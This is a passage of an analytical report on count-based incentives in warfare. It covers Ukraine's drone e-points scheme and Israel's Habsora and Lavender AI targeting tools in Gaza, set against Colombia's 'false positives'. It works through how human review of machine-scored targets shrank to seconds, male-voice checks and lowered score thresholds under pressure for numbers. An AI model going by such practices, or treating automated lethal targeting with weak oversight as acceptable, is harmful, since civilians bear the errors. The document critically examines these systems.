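| What the unit does | Points | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kills or badly wounds an infantryman | 12 | Brave1's director, in Janes; the defence minister in 2025, in The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| The same | About 6 | Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency*, mid-2026 |
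| Kills or badly wounds a drone operator | Twice an infantryman, so 24 if the infantryman is worth 12 | The Philadelphia Inquirer; total calculated |
| Immobilises a tank | 20 | Janes |
| Destroys a tank | 40 | Janes |
| Destroys a mobile rocket launcher | Up to 50 | Euromaidan Press |
| Shoots down a jet-powered attack drone | Five times an ordinary Shahed-type drone | Defence ministry, December 2026 |

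The six is probably an old value, since the ministry doubled the points for soldiers in September 2025 and twice six is twelve.

### How the ministry steers units

Changing the points for a target changes which targets crews look for. When killing a soldier earned six points, destroying a tank for 40 earned nearly as much as killing seven soldiers. Now that killing a soldier earns 12, destroying a tank earns slightly more than killing three, if the tank's value has not changed. Hrytseniuk says the ministry raised the points for killing soldiers because Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front and was sending small groups of infantry forward.

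The ministry has kept adjusting the list. In March 2026 it added a multiplier for new ways of using unmanned systems, and in April it made drone operators worth twice as many points as infantrymen. In December it raised the points for downing jet-powered drones, as Laichter (2026) reports in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*. Units also earn points for reconnaissance, logistics and evacuating the wounded, which partly addresses the problem of staff neglecting unmeasured work. hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* mentions a plan to adjust points for strike distance.

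Public reports mention no extra points for strikes made with the help of AI. The multiplier for new methods might cover some of them.

ArmyInform's *Nearly 820,000 Targets Hit and 240,000 Russians Eliminated* (2026) gives the programme's official totals for 2025 in its title. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* (2025) reports 18,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded in September 2025, when 400 units were taking part, up from 95 in August. For March 2026, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, claimed more than 35,300 killed or seriously wounded. He said that raising the points awarded for enemy soldiers had "paid off", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026).

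Doubling the points may have contributed, but many more units had also joined by March, and about 95% of drone units were in the scheme by April. The Philadelphia Inquirer also notes that Russia was sending large numbers of men forward and that its losses tend to rise in autumn and winter, when there is less foliage to hide in. These other factors would have raised the total even if the points had not changed.

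### Do the points serve the campaign?

Ukraine's leaders have a goal for attrition close to the crossover point that American planners looked for in Vietnam. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky called about 50,000 Russian losses a month the "optimal level", because it would exceed the reinforcements Russia could send. The March total is about 70% of that. Fedorov nevertheless said in May that for five months in a row Russia had lost more troops than it could mobilise.

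Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the casualty figures do not separate the dead from the wounded, some of whom may return to fight. Franz-Stefan Gady, an analyst in Vienna, thinks Russia has probably been losing more men than it recruits, but says its forces are not shrinking significantly and will not run out of men. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the losses are preventing Russia from building reserves. He says that "just killing Russian infantry" will not win the war and that Ukraine needs to strike further behind the front.

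The doubled points for drone operators fit Kofman's view that most of the fighting is now between the two sides' drone units. But they strengthen an incentive that the RUSI paper on European targeting warned about, to hunt drone crews one by one instead of using reconnaissance to find the supply hubs behind them. The planned adjustment for distance would counter this incentive if the ministry makes it large enough.

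Ranking and rewarding units by points also gives two crews a reason to chase the same soldier when one drone would be enough. There is little public evidence that this happens. *Exchange of e-points for drones*, a page on the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, describes a video in which two pilots from one unit race each other for points, and calls the rivalry inspiring. The unit itself released the video, which doesn't show that the race wasted any drones.

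A more likely distortion is in which units get drones. Units on busy parts of the front find more targets, so they earn more points and can buy more drones, while units on quiet parts may be short when an attack comes. In June 2026 Fedorov announced a guaranteed monthly minimum of drones for units because supply between brigades was uneven, as Алєксєєв (2026) reports in *Федоров анонсував новий стандарт забезпечення Сил оборони дронами*. Units order through the scheme in addition to their central supply, so the points may have caused only part of the unevenness, or none of it.

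### Who checks, and how fast the rules change

In Colombia, the unit that did the killing also wrote the report, and any outside check by a local prosecutor or judge came after the reward. The UN investigator cited an estimate that as many as 98.5% of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished. In Ukraine, officials outside the unit see the evidence before they award any points, which makes it much harder to invent a kill.

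Video can show that a drone hit a man, but often not how badly he was hurt, and it cannot show whether another strike would have mattered more. A points table also doesn't settle how to treat some of what video records. In one attack in April 2026, a soldier threw his hands above his head and ran before the drone reached him, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, whose account doesn't establish whether he was trying to surrender. The reporters could not independently verify the brigade's videos. The ministry that verifies the claims also publishes the totals as proof that its programme works, so it has some interest in accepting the claims.

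Ukraine checks kills better than Colombia did, and it is also fighting a different kind of war. Colombian soldiers were fighting guerrillas who could pass for villagers, so they could murder villagers and report them as guerrillas. Ukrainian crews mostly attack soldiers and vehicles near a front line, in a zone that few civilians still enter. A video rule in Colombia would probably have prevented many murders, but soldiers who dressed bodies as guerrillas and planted guns could also have staged videos.

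Ukraine changed its rules much faster than Colombia did. In Colombia, soldiers' murders of civilians rose from 2003, and the magazine Cambio named them "false positives" in September 2007. The government began to rewrite Directive 29 only after the press reported in 2008 that soldiers had abducted and killed 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá. Ukraine's ministry doubled the points for killing Russian soldiers a month after the new scheme began and has revised the list several times since.

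The changes that Ukrainian officials have announced mostly respond to Russian tactics, which units willingly report. Colombia's rule-makers had to correct something their own units hid until journalists and victims' families exposed it. Ukraine's secrecy about the points list would make a similar discovery harder, because outsiders cannot work out exactly what a unit gains from each strike.

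## Israel's target bank and the Habsora system

Colombia and Ukraine rewarded units for the enemies they killed. In 2019 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) set up a division to produce targets, which commanders could count before any strikes took place. The division uses software called Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", to find buildings that may be worth bombing. In 2023 Israel struck Gaza at more than twice the daily rate of any of its four previous major operations there, and sources disagree about how much Habsora contributed to this rate.

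### Running out of targets

In earlier wars in the Gaza Strip, the Palestinian territory that the armed Islamist movement Hamas controlled, the Israeli air force would hit every target it knew of within a few weeks. Noah Sylvia cites this shortage of targets as the reason for the new division in a RUSI commentary, *Israel's Targeting AI*. Hundreds of soldiers and analysts combine drone footage, intercepted communications, surveillance data and public information into a target bank, a stock of targets prepared before a war.

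The fullest account of the division is *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation published by the Israel-based +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call less than two months into the 2023 war. The reporters interviewed seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, whom they quote anonymously. Sources who had served in earlier operations said that the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day and had nothing of military value left to hit after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. The IDF treated this shortage as a problem of supply rather than as a sign that more bombing might achieve little.

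The division already existed during the 2021 shortage. Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, told the Israeli news outlet Ynet that the division generated 100 new targets a day during that operation, whereas in the past the military had at times created 50 a year in Gaza. If both Kochavi and the anonymous sources are right, the division was adding targets at that rate while the air force was running out of important ones. Either many of the new targets had little value, or aircraft struck the valuable ones as fast as analysts found them.

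### Targets struck per operation

+972 Magazine compiled the totals in this table. The daily rates are calculated from them.

| Operation | Days | Targets struck | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast Lead, 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| Pillar of Defense, 2012 | 8 | About 1,500 | 188 |
| Protective Edge, 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| Guardian of the Walls, 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| The 2023 war, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

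Kochavi's figure of 50 targets a year cannot cover everything the IDF attacked, because at that rate analysts would have needed 68 years to find the targets struck in 2008. He may have meant only targets that analysts prepared in peacetime. His figure of 100 a day is a wartime rate, and in war enemy fire and movement reveal previously unknown targets. His comparison therefore probably exaggerates the division's effect, although the increase may still have been large.

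The two daily rates for 2021 also give a rough idea of how a target bank empties:

tomorrow's bank = today's bank + new targets − targets struck

With 100 new targets and 136 strikes a day, the bank would have shrunk by 36 targets a day, or about 400 over 11 days. With the same output and the 2023 strike rate, it would have shrunk by 329 a day, or about 11,500 over 35 days. The IDF must therefore have started the 2023 war with a huge bank, found new targets much faster than in 2021, or done some combination of the two. Earlier in 2023, the official in charge of the bank told The Jerusalem Post that the military could, for the first time, generate targets faster than it attacked them.

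The bombing was fastest at the start. The IDF's spokesperson reported 2,687 targets struck in the first five days, about 540 a day. Elliott writes in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the air force announced 3,600 in its first 100 hours, about 860 a day. The two periods may differ by up to a day, and the figures may also count targets differently, since one compound can be a single target or several.

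### What Habsora does

The IDF says it first used Habsora in an operation in 2021. IDF (2024), an official account, updated in October 2026, of the military's data tools, describes a program that combines data from separate datasets and suggests physical objects that are more likely to have a military connection. An analyst then investigates the suggestion. The military uses a separate tool, Lavender, for information about people.

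Elliott, a war crimes researcher, describes how this might work. If the military had a satellite image, phone data and an informer's report that all linked a militant to the same address, the software would suggest that address to anyone interested in him. Elliott thinks the address would very often be his family's home.

Sylvia doubts that Habsora does much more than this. To create a finished target, a system would have to accept many kinds of data, judge how far to trust each item, merge them with existing records and estimate civilian deaths. That would make it far more advanced than any other system he knows armed forces to be using. He also doubts that commanders would trust recommendations that came without reasons. They would want several people to check each one, which would use up some of the time the software saved. He thinks it more likely that Habsora finds patterns and people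 then create the targets.

His doubts are about how much the software decides, and it could greatly increase the count even if he is right. According to RUSI's commentary, even a tool that only sorts intelligence would help the division produce targets faster. Software that cuts the search for an address from a day to a minute lets analysts open many more files, even if they write each one themselves.

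### How the division judged its staff

A source who had worked in the targets division told +972 Magazine that its staff prepared targets automatically from a checklist, had no time to examine them in depth, and felt that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". A former intelligence officer, describing what Habsora made possible, said the emphasis was on quantity, not quality.

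Both descriptions fit Holmström and Milgrom's model. But the evidence that the division judged its staff by the count is one anonymous person's impression, not a written rule or a promotion record. Public statements are better evidence that senior officers valued the count. Both Kochavi and the official in charge of the bank presented the number of targets the division produced as proof of its success.

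The kinds of homes the IDF attacked also changed. In 2008 Yoav Gallant, then the general in charge of operations in Gaza, said Israel was hitting the homes of senior Hamas officials after warning their families. In 2014, strikes on family homes killed 606 people, about a quarter of all civilian deaths in that war. In 2023, sources told +972 Magazine, the military could mark the home of a Hamas fighter of any rank as a target. Each target's file gave the number of civilians a strike would probably kill. Under an instruction called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike any target for which that number was five or fewer. One security official said that in his time, a strike on a home with that estimate would be approved only if a senior commander lived there.

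This rule change greatly increased the number of possible targets. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. If each had a separate home, a division producing 100 targets a day would need 300 days to work through them. The sources said that senior officials went into tunnels as soon as fighting began, which left the homes of lower-ranking men as the ones the software could still help the military find. In Laos, Igloo White had similarly drawn attention to the trucks its sensors detected best.

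Some officers also accepted less certain locations. One source said that after 7 October a senior officer told his staff to kill as many Hamas operatives as possible. According to the source, they sometimes fired on a wide area indicated by a phone signal because narrowing it down would have taken a little more work. The analysts in the invented targeting cell also gave up certainty to save work when they switched to one-hour files.

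### Power targets

By 11 October 2023, four days after Hamas led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the IDF had struck 2,687 targets. That day its spokesperson described 1,329 of them as "power targets", the military's term for high-rise blocks in city centres and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices.

Three intelligence sources who had planned or carried out such strikes in earlier operations told +972 Magazine that the purpose was "civil pressure", meaning that the destruction was supposed to shock residents into turning on Hamas. One said that officers had asked his team for towers in which half a floor could be linked to Hamas, and that he understood the floor to be an excuse for bringing down the building. Others said the file always contained some military connection, but usually not one that justified the scale of the attack. According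 to a former intelligence official, Hamas had something in every building in Gaza, so anyone who wanted to could turn a tower into a target. If so, only the number of buildings limited the number of possible power targets.

The military rejects this description. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, told reporters that every attack had a legitimate military target, although aircraft had struck whole neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner". The spokesperson said the strikes had damaged headquarters and other assets that armed groups kept inside residential buildings.

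Israel bombed four such buildings at the end of the 2014 war and nine in 2021. The increase to 1,329 is so large that the military may have changed what it counted as well as what it bombed. It may have included smaller buildings or counted several targets in one block. It reported 182 power targets in one neighbourhood of Gaza City and 312 in another, while the satellite images it gave reporters showed dozens of destroyed buildings.

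In earlier operations, the military's procedure was to empty a tower before bombing it, which took two or three hours of phone calls, warning shots and drone checks. One source said that the people who prepared power targets therefore did not have to consider civilian deaths and assumed there would always be none. +972 Magazine found at least two towers that collapsed in 2023 without warning. Residents of one, the Al-Taj building, said that about 120 people were buried under it. If commanders struck a building from the target bank without emptying it, they were relying on an assumption of zero civilian deaths that no longer held.

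There is little evidence that power targets served the campaign objective. In 2018 an air force officer said strikes on them had "a very significant effect on the other side", but he did not say how the military had measured it. A security source said the 2021 strikes were meant to put pressure on Hamas and give Israelis an image of victory, and that they failed because Hamas did not care about the buildings. Dell and Querubin found that bombing near inhabited areas in South Vietnam strengthened the insurgents, though the two wars differ in many ways.

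Power targets are also weak evidence of Habsora's influence. The sources described officers asking people to look for suitable buildings, and the surge came in the first five days, when the IDF could still draw on its target bank. Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct. 7* (2024) summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that the military turned to a new AI system after using up its database of vetted targets.

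### Orders from the top

According to the Israeli columnist Nahum Barnea, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu demanded far more strikes on 9 October 2023, the third day of the war. When Herzi Halevi, the IDF's chief of staff, told him that the military was bombing 1,500 targets a day, Netanyahu reportedly banged on the table and asked, "Why not 5,000?" When he heard that the IDF lacked the intelligence for so many, he replied, "I'm not interested in targets. Take down houses, bomb with everything you have."

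Barnea published the account in Ynet, and Anzalone (2025) summarised it for Antiwar.com in *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence*. The summary doesn't identify Barnea's sources and includes no response from Netanyahu or the military. A recording may not exist. Middle East Eye's *Netanyahu ordered army not to record military headquarters meetings* cites a Haaretz report that the army stopped recording meetings in its underground headquarters in the days after 7 October, on Netanyahu's orders. The Times of Israel's *As mistrust in security establishment peaked, PM had IDF chief patted down* cites a New York Times report that Netanyahu's aides wanted to prevent damaging leaks, and that his meetings with generals later moved to a room where only the aides could record.

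Halevi's reported figure is also higher than the public totals, which imply 540 to 860 targets a day. It is close to the number of bombs, since 6,000 in 100 hours is 1,440 a day, so someone between the meeting and the article may have confused bombs with targets. Netanyahu's reported demand differs from General Clark's goal of 2,000 targets in Kosovo because Clark wanted his planners to produce target files, whereas Netanyahu, on this account, did not care whether files existed. The IDF's actual rate was far below 5,000 targets a day, at which it would have passed its 35-day total in just over three days.

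The orders that The New York Times reported probably had more influence on the number of strikes. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the IDF gave mid-ranking officers wider authority to attack Hamas targets. The next day, it allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and two days later it lifted that limit, according to Ynet. IDF sources said the limit was a precaution to hold down the number of strikes. If so, lifting it removed a constraint on the count. Israel fired about 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, more than in the next eight months combined.

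In its published reply (IDF, 2025), the military said that claims in the article and similar reports were inaccurate or lacked context, and stressed the urgency of repelling an invasion by thousands of fighters. However, on 9 October 2023 its spokesperson, Daniel Hagari, had said the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy".

### The military's account of its approval procedure

In its 2024 account, the IDF denies that Habsora selects targets or can serve as the sole basis for one. According to the military, a suggestion becomes a strike only after several people have acted on it:

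1. The software suggests that an analyst look at an object.
2. The analyst examines the sources behind the suggestion, consults others if they are relevant, and decides whether the object meets the legal definition of a military objective.
3. An authorised intelligence officer approves the analyst's finding.
4. An operational commander hears from other specialists and decides whether to strike, weighing the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians in each case.

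The IDF adds that its procedures do not permit strikes by category. That claim is hard to reconcile with the testimony about "Collateral Damage 5", unless commanders treated that instruction as an upper limit and still assessed each home separately.

The military has also changed how it describes the software. In November 2023 its spokesperson said that Habsora used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", and Kochavi spoke of a machine that generated them. The IDF's account, as updated in October 2026, says its tools cannot generate targets on their own. Both descriptions could be accurate if officials had earlier used "target" loosely to mean a suggestion that an analyst still had to check. Some of the target counts they celebrated may then have included unconfirmed suggestions.

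Elliott thinks the military is largely describing what its tools were designed for and how the procedure should work, while the anonymous sources are describing how people used the tools in the first weeks. He argues that a tool for finding leads became a tool for validating them. Tal Mimran, an Israeli academic who defends the procedure, says that lawyers and commanders sometimes send proposed targets back. Elliott replies that targets were arriving at about 36 an hour, which he finds hard to reconcile with diligent review.

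Cox, a former military lawyer, objected to Elliott's argument in a comment below the article. He wrote that lawyers need not review every file and often cannot in large-scale combat. He also warned against building an analysis on unnamed sources, and thought it just as reasonable to conclude that the IDF had used technology to improve its targeting while complying with the law. His point about lawyers is persuasive, since a high rate does not by itself prove that anyone broke the rules. But the division's member said that the analysts had no time, not that lawyers were missing, and the military's procedure depends on the analysts' examination.

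### What neither account settles

Leaving aside targets that people find without the software, the number of strikes it leads to depends on three things:

strikes a day = suggestions a day × share that analysts confirm × share that commanders approve

If the software made 900 suggestions a day, analysts confirmed half, and commanders approved 30% of those, there would be 135 strikes a day, about the rate in 2021. The number would rise to about 430, the rate in 2023, if the software made 2,850 suggestions and the percentages stayed the same, or if it still made 900 and commanders approved 95% of the confirmed ones. The suggestion counts and percentages are invented, and Israel has published only the total number of strikes.

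The IDF's account doesn't include figures for how many suggestions Habsora makes, how many its analysts reject, or how many targets were found after a strike to match their files. Without that last figure, nobody outside the military can work out the system's precision. The account also doesn't mention how the division evaluates its staff. Anonymous sources describe this, but they cannot establish how widespread the pressure on staff was, and several were recalling earlier operations. The strongest evidence for Habsora's influence is that analysts kept finding targets after the bank ran out. But the military loosened its rules on civilian deaths and junior fighters' homes in the same weeks, so the software and the new rules could each account for part of the increase.

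The strikes' effect on Hamas is also uncertain. By late November 2023, the military estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 armed Palestinians, or 3% to 10% of Hamas's estimated membership. That is at most one for every five targets struck, though some targets were tunnels or launchers with nobody inside, and there may have been more dead fighters under the rubble. Gaza's Government Media Office, which Hamas runs, reported 14,800 deaths in total by 23 November, including about 6,000 children and 4,000 women.

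### The air force objects, 2025

By the spring of 2025, officers in the Israeli air force and military intelligence were pointing to a decline in high-value targets, and sources said that more aggressive strikes had brought no measurable improvement on the battlefield. Yaniv Asor, the head of Southern Command, approved the next day's targets each night, and the air force chose the weapons and authorised the flights. Tomer Bar, the head of the air force, began to approve every strike personally, according to Ynet's *Gaza war exposes rifts within IDF over civilian casualties*. His pilots were finding that strikes killed more civilians than they had been told to expect. The IDF replied that its branches were fully coordinated and that it was taking steps to reduce harm to civilians.

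A few months later, Bar told a meeting of more than 20 senior officers that many of the strikes Southern Command requested were unprofessional. Asor accused him of being detached from the field. A defence official said that the command had changed its definition of acceptable harm so far that the harm outweighed the benefit, for example when it killed many civilians to hit low-level fighters. The military confirmed the details of the meeting but declined to comment, according to Ynet's *IDF generals clash over Gaza strike policy*. Neither report blames Habsora or a goal for the number of strikes. They concern whether the remaining targets were worth hitting, which could be judged against the stated objective of Israel's operation at the time, to press Hamas into a deal to release its hostages. When the generals met, the operation was almost over and there was no deal.

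## Lavender and the score threshold

Habsora suggests buildings to analysts. For people, Israeli intelligence used a separate system called Lavender. Six intelligence officers who served in the 2023 war described it anonymously in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). They said that it scored almost every resident of Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant, and that officers treated people above a certain score as possible targets. The Guardian published a similar account based on the same officers' accounts, which +972 Magazine had shared with it (Fortune, 2024).

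In earlier wars, an officer who proposed killing a commander at home had to collect evidence that the man held a senior post in Hamas's armed wing, find his address and phone number, and learn when he was at home. Staffs could do this for a few dozen men. The sources said that once the military began to attack fighters of any rank at home, it needed a quick way to identify junior members, whom it had not routinely tracked. "Once you go automatic, target generation goes crazy," said a senior officer whom the magazine calls B.

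Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, proposed such a system in a book he published under a pen name in 2021. He described people as a bottleneck in wartime and complained that however many of them an army assigns to the work, "you still cannot produce enough targets per day". His "target machine" could create tens of thousands of targets and leave the decision to attack to humans. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that under Sariel the unit had cut its Arabic specialists, and that 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technology when the war began, twice the share of a decade earlier. The change probably left fewer people who could judge the software's suggestions by listening to a conversation.

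### From features to a score

Data scientists gave Lavender information about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software identified features these men had in common, then searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Someone with several of these features received a high score on a scale from 1 to 100. Sariel's book gives examples of useful features, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Families fleeing bombardment also move often and lose their phones, so some of these features probably became less informative once the war began.

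Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation in which the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which the training data contain confirmed members of one group, here militants, and a much larger number of unclassified people. The software therefore has no confirmed civilians to compare the militants with, and Human Rights Watch concludes that its results depend largely on guesswork.

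A score divides people into militants and civilians only once somebody chooses a threshold. The officer who gave the presentation said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." The number of people marked therefore depended partly on a human decision. Four of the sources put the number at about 37,000, most of them supposedly junior militants. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number changed constantly, depending on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is".

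### The sample that found 90%

According to the sources, officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked. They found that it had marked about 90% of them correctly, a measure of precision that the officers called accuracy. The military then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

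A random sample of this size gives a fairly good estimate. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share the staff found to be correct and n is the number of people they checked. With p at 0.9 and 400 people, the margin is 2.9 percentage points, and with 300 people it is 3.4. The true precision was therefore probably between 87% and 93%. If it had stayed in that range when Lavender marked 37,000 people, between about 2,600 and 4,800 of them would have been errors.

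The estimate applies only to the threshold in force when the staff drew the sample, and there is reason to doubt that precision was still 90% with 37,000 people marked. If it was, 33,300 of them were militants. Israel estimated Hamas's strength in Gaza at about 30,000. Members of Islamic Jihad could make up the difference, but unless the two groups together were much larger than 33,300, Lavender would have had to find nearly every militant. It would also have had to wrongly mark no more than about one in 600 of everybody else.

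The sources also described the result of the check in two ways, either that 10% of the people checked were not affiliated with Hamas or that 10% were not members of its military wing. The difference matters because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil servants. If staff accepted any affiliation, the share of fighters was lower than 90%.

### When targets ran short

B. said that his superiors constantly pressed for more targets and "really shouted at us". On a day when too few people scored high enough for a strike to be authorised, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

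He also said that the military sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that Lavender then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. B. thought it would be a shame to waste bombs on them, because they helped Hamas govern but did not endanger soldiers. American troops in the Mekong Delta had counted farmers as Viet Cong after killing them, whereas on B.'s account a broader definition in Gaza could classify civilians as enemies before anyone attacked them.

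Another source added people to the tracking software. Several programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, followed marked people by their phones and alerted an officer when one entered his family's home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function. The source said that in one day he added about 1,200 people "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. At the 100 targets a day that Kochavi had praised, the targets division would have needed 12 days to produce that many. The source may not have needed to lower the threshold, since another source said officers copied names into the tracker from lists the target system had already produced.

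It may seem strange that officers ran out of targets with tens of thousands of people marked. One of them, C., even said that "the targets never end". But a name could lead to a strike only if the software also located the person and the expected civilian deaths were within the limit:

strikes a day = people being tracked × chance of finding each one at home that day × share of homes within the civilian limit

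Suppose, with invented numbers, that the military tracks 20,000 people, finds 2% of them at home on a given day, and may strike half of those homes. That gives 200 strikes a day. Tracking 37,000 people would raise the number to 370. Tracking the original 20,000 but loosening the civilian limit until 90% of the homes qualify would raise it to 360. The extra 1,200 people would add about 12 strikes a day. B. said the limit for a junior militant was 15 civilians in the first week and then fell to five, which made it "really difficult for us to attack" because whole families were at home. The military later raised the limit again.

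Unlike raising the civilian limit, lowering the threshold makes the list of marked people less accurate, because it adds people with lower scores. In another invented example, the military marks 20,000 people, 90% of whom are militants, then lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 more, only 60% of whom are militants.

| Invented example | People marked | Militants | Errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
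| Above the original threshold | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 90% |
| Added by lowering the threshold | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 | 60% |
| Total | 37,000 | 28,200 | 8,800 | 76% |

The list nearly doubles, the number of militants on it rises by more than half, and the number of errors more than quadruples. An officer who still relied on the original sample would expect 3,700 errors when there are actually 8,800. Even a new sample of the whole list would understate the problem, because it would give an accuracy of 76%, while the decision to lower the threshold depends on the 60% accuracy among the added names. The drop from 90% to 60% is an example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

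Widening the definition of an operative would be harder to detect. If the military counts a civil defence worker as an operative, a staff member who checks his file will record the classification as correct. Measured precision could stay at 90% while the share of fighters on the list fell.

B.'s account of the threshold is one man's testimony, but there is stronger evidence of the pressure. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Five officers said that the military encouraged many intelligence officers to propose a certain number of targets each day. This is the clearest report of a quota in the Gaza war, though it does not give the number or show that anyone faced consequences for missing it. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at the American military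 academy at West Point, warned that mid-ranking officers could mistake the short-lived limit of 500 endangered civilians a day for a quota.

### The check that the person was male

Before a strike on a junior militant's home, the sources said, the only required identity check was that the target was a man. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was almost certainly a mistake. B. said that officers checked more carefully at first, but once they had decided that Lavender was usually right, they only listened for whether the voice on the phone was male.

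Checking for a male voice could not catch errors in which the wrong person was also a man, and most of the errors the sources described were of that kind. Lavender sometimes marked militants' relatives, men who had the same name and nickname as a militant, and police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants. B. thought the most common error occurred when a militant gave his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". A male voice would then seem to confirm that the officers had found their target.

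If one in five of the 8,800 errors in the invented example were women, the check would remove those 1,760 women from the list. The remaining 35,240 people would still include 7,040 errors, and precision would rise from 76% to 80%. One source said that age was not a condition either, and that Lavender marked some minors.

Checking a sample of voices would also have revealed little about a deeper problem in the training data. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the data. He objected that some of them were civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants.

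An invented example shows how such a choice could affect people who never worked for the ministry. Suppose the team trains the software on 800 fighters and 200 civil defence workers, all with the same label. Ten of the fighters and 150 of the civil defence workers often phone a municipal emergency office, as does 1% of the general population. The rate among the fighters alone is 1.25%, so the calls are almost no help in identifying a fighter. But the rate among all 1,000 people with the label is 16%, 16 times that of the population. The software would treat the calls as strong evidence of militancy and raise the scores of ambulance drivers, hospital clerks and anyone else who often phones that office.

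The effect would be stronger if the military defined its enemies more broadly. Human Rights Watch points out that in the West Bank the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups" and detained people merely for belonging to them. Human Rights Watch does not know whether Lavender's trainers used definitions this broad, but warns that if they did, the scores would have the same bias.

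### Twenty seconds or five hours

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds checking each person's identity, did dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human" in these checks. A separate estimate of civilian deaths still had to follow before a strike.

The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, reported a much wider range. In the early days of the war, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the military's targets centre, and analysts took anywhere from three minutes to five hours to vet a suggestion from Habsora or Lavender. If all 300 had spent 12 hours a day reviewing only the 37,000 people Lavender marked, the work would have taken 51 days at five hours each, about six hours at three minutes each, and less than an hour at 20 seconds each. A commander who wanted thousands of targets within a few weeks could not have had most of them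 reviewed for five hours.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied how West Point cadets respond to advice from software. In a footnote to that study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, they call reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike "likely incorrect", and say that the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence that commanders accepted. The footnote cites only the article in The Washington Post.

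That article gives weak support for the correction. Besides the range of three minutes to five hours, it reports that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the person was male, which matches B.'s account. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources or analysts to validate a Lavender prediction. Two people said the military reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier described poorly trained troops in the Gaza division who attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Another person thought it acceptable to halve the work in wartime, but said "then they sometimes cut all the work".

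The footnote's other point, about commanders, is better supported and fits B.'s testimony, because choosing a threshold means choosing how much confidence to require. Experts in law and military AI made a similar argument in a later +972 Magazine article, attributing the destruction in Gaza to human decisions rather than to out-of-control software.

The length of the review probably depended on the unit and the week. At least eight officers told Kingsley that verification varied between units. Some officers would confirm a man as a militant only if they overheard him speaking about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units it was enough for Lavender to list him. Elite units had more time to find small numbers of senior leaders, while units in the infantry divisions preparing to invade had very little time to compile much longer lists of low-ranking men.

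### What the military denies

On the day the first reports appeared, the IDF said that it used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one, according to The Washington Times (2024). The IDF describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says that staff regularly update the database and verify its data, and that the database is not a list of people approved for attack. It also says that an analyst must examine the evidence for each target under the approval procedure that also covers Habsora. The IDF told Kingsley that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

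Part of this description has independent support. Sixteen soldiers and officials told Kingsley that Lavender was one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. But six officers said the databases sometimes contained outdated information, which makes it easier to mistake a civilian for a fighter.

The claim that the military does not try to predict who is a militant is harder to accept. Three people told The Washington Post that Lavender, which they said the military developed in 2020, scores each person on how likely they are to be a militant. The head of the data science centre had also publicly described a tool that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants. The military's claim and this description could both be true if the tool was not Lavender, or if the military regards a score as a way of sorting intelligence rather than a prediction.

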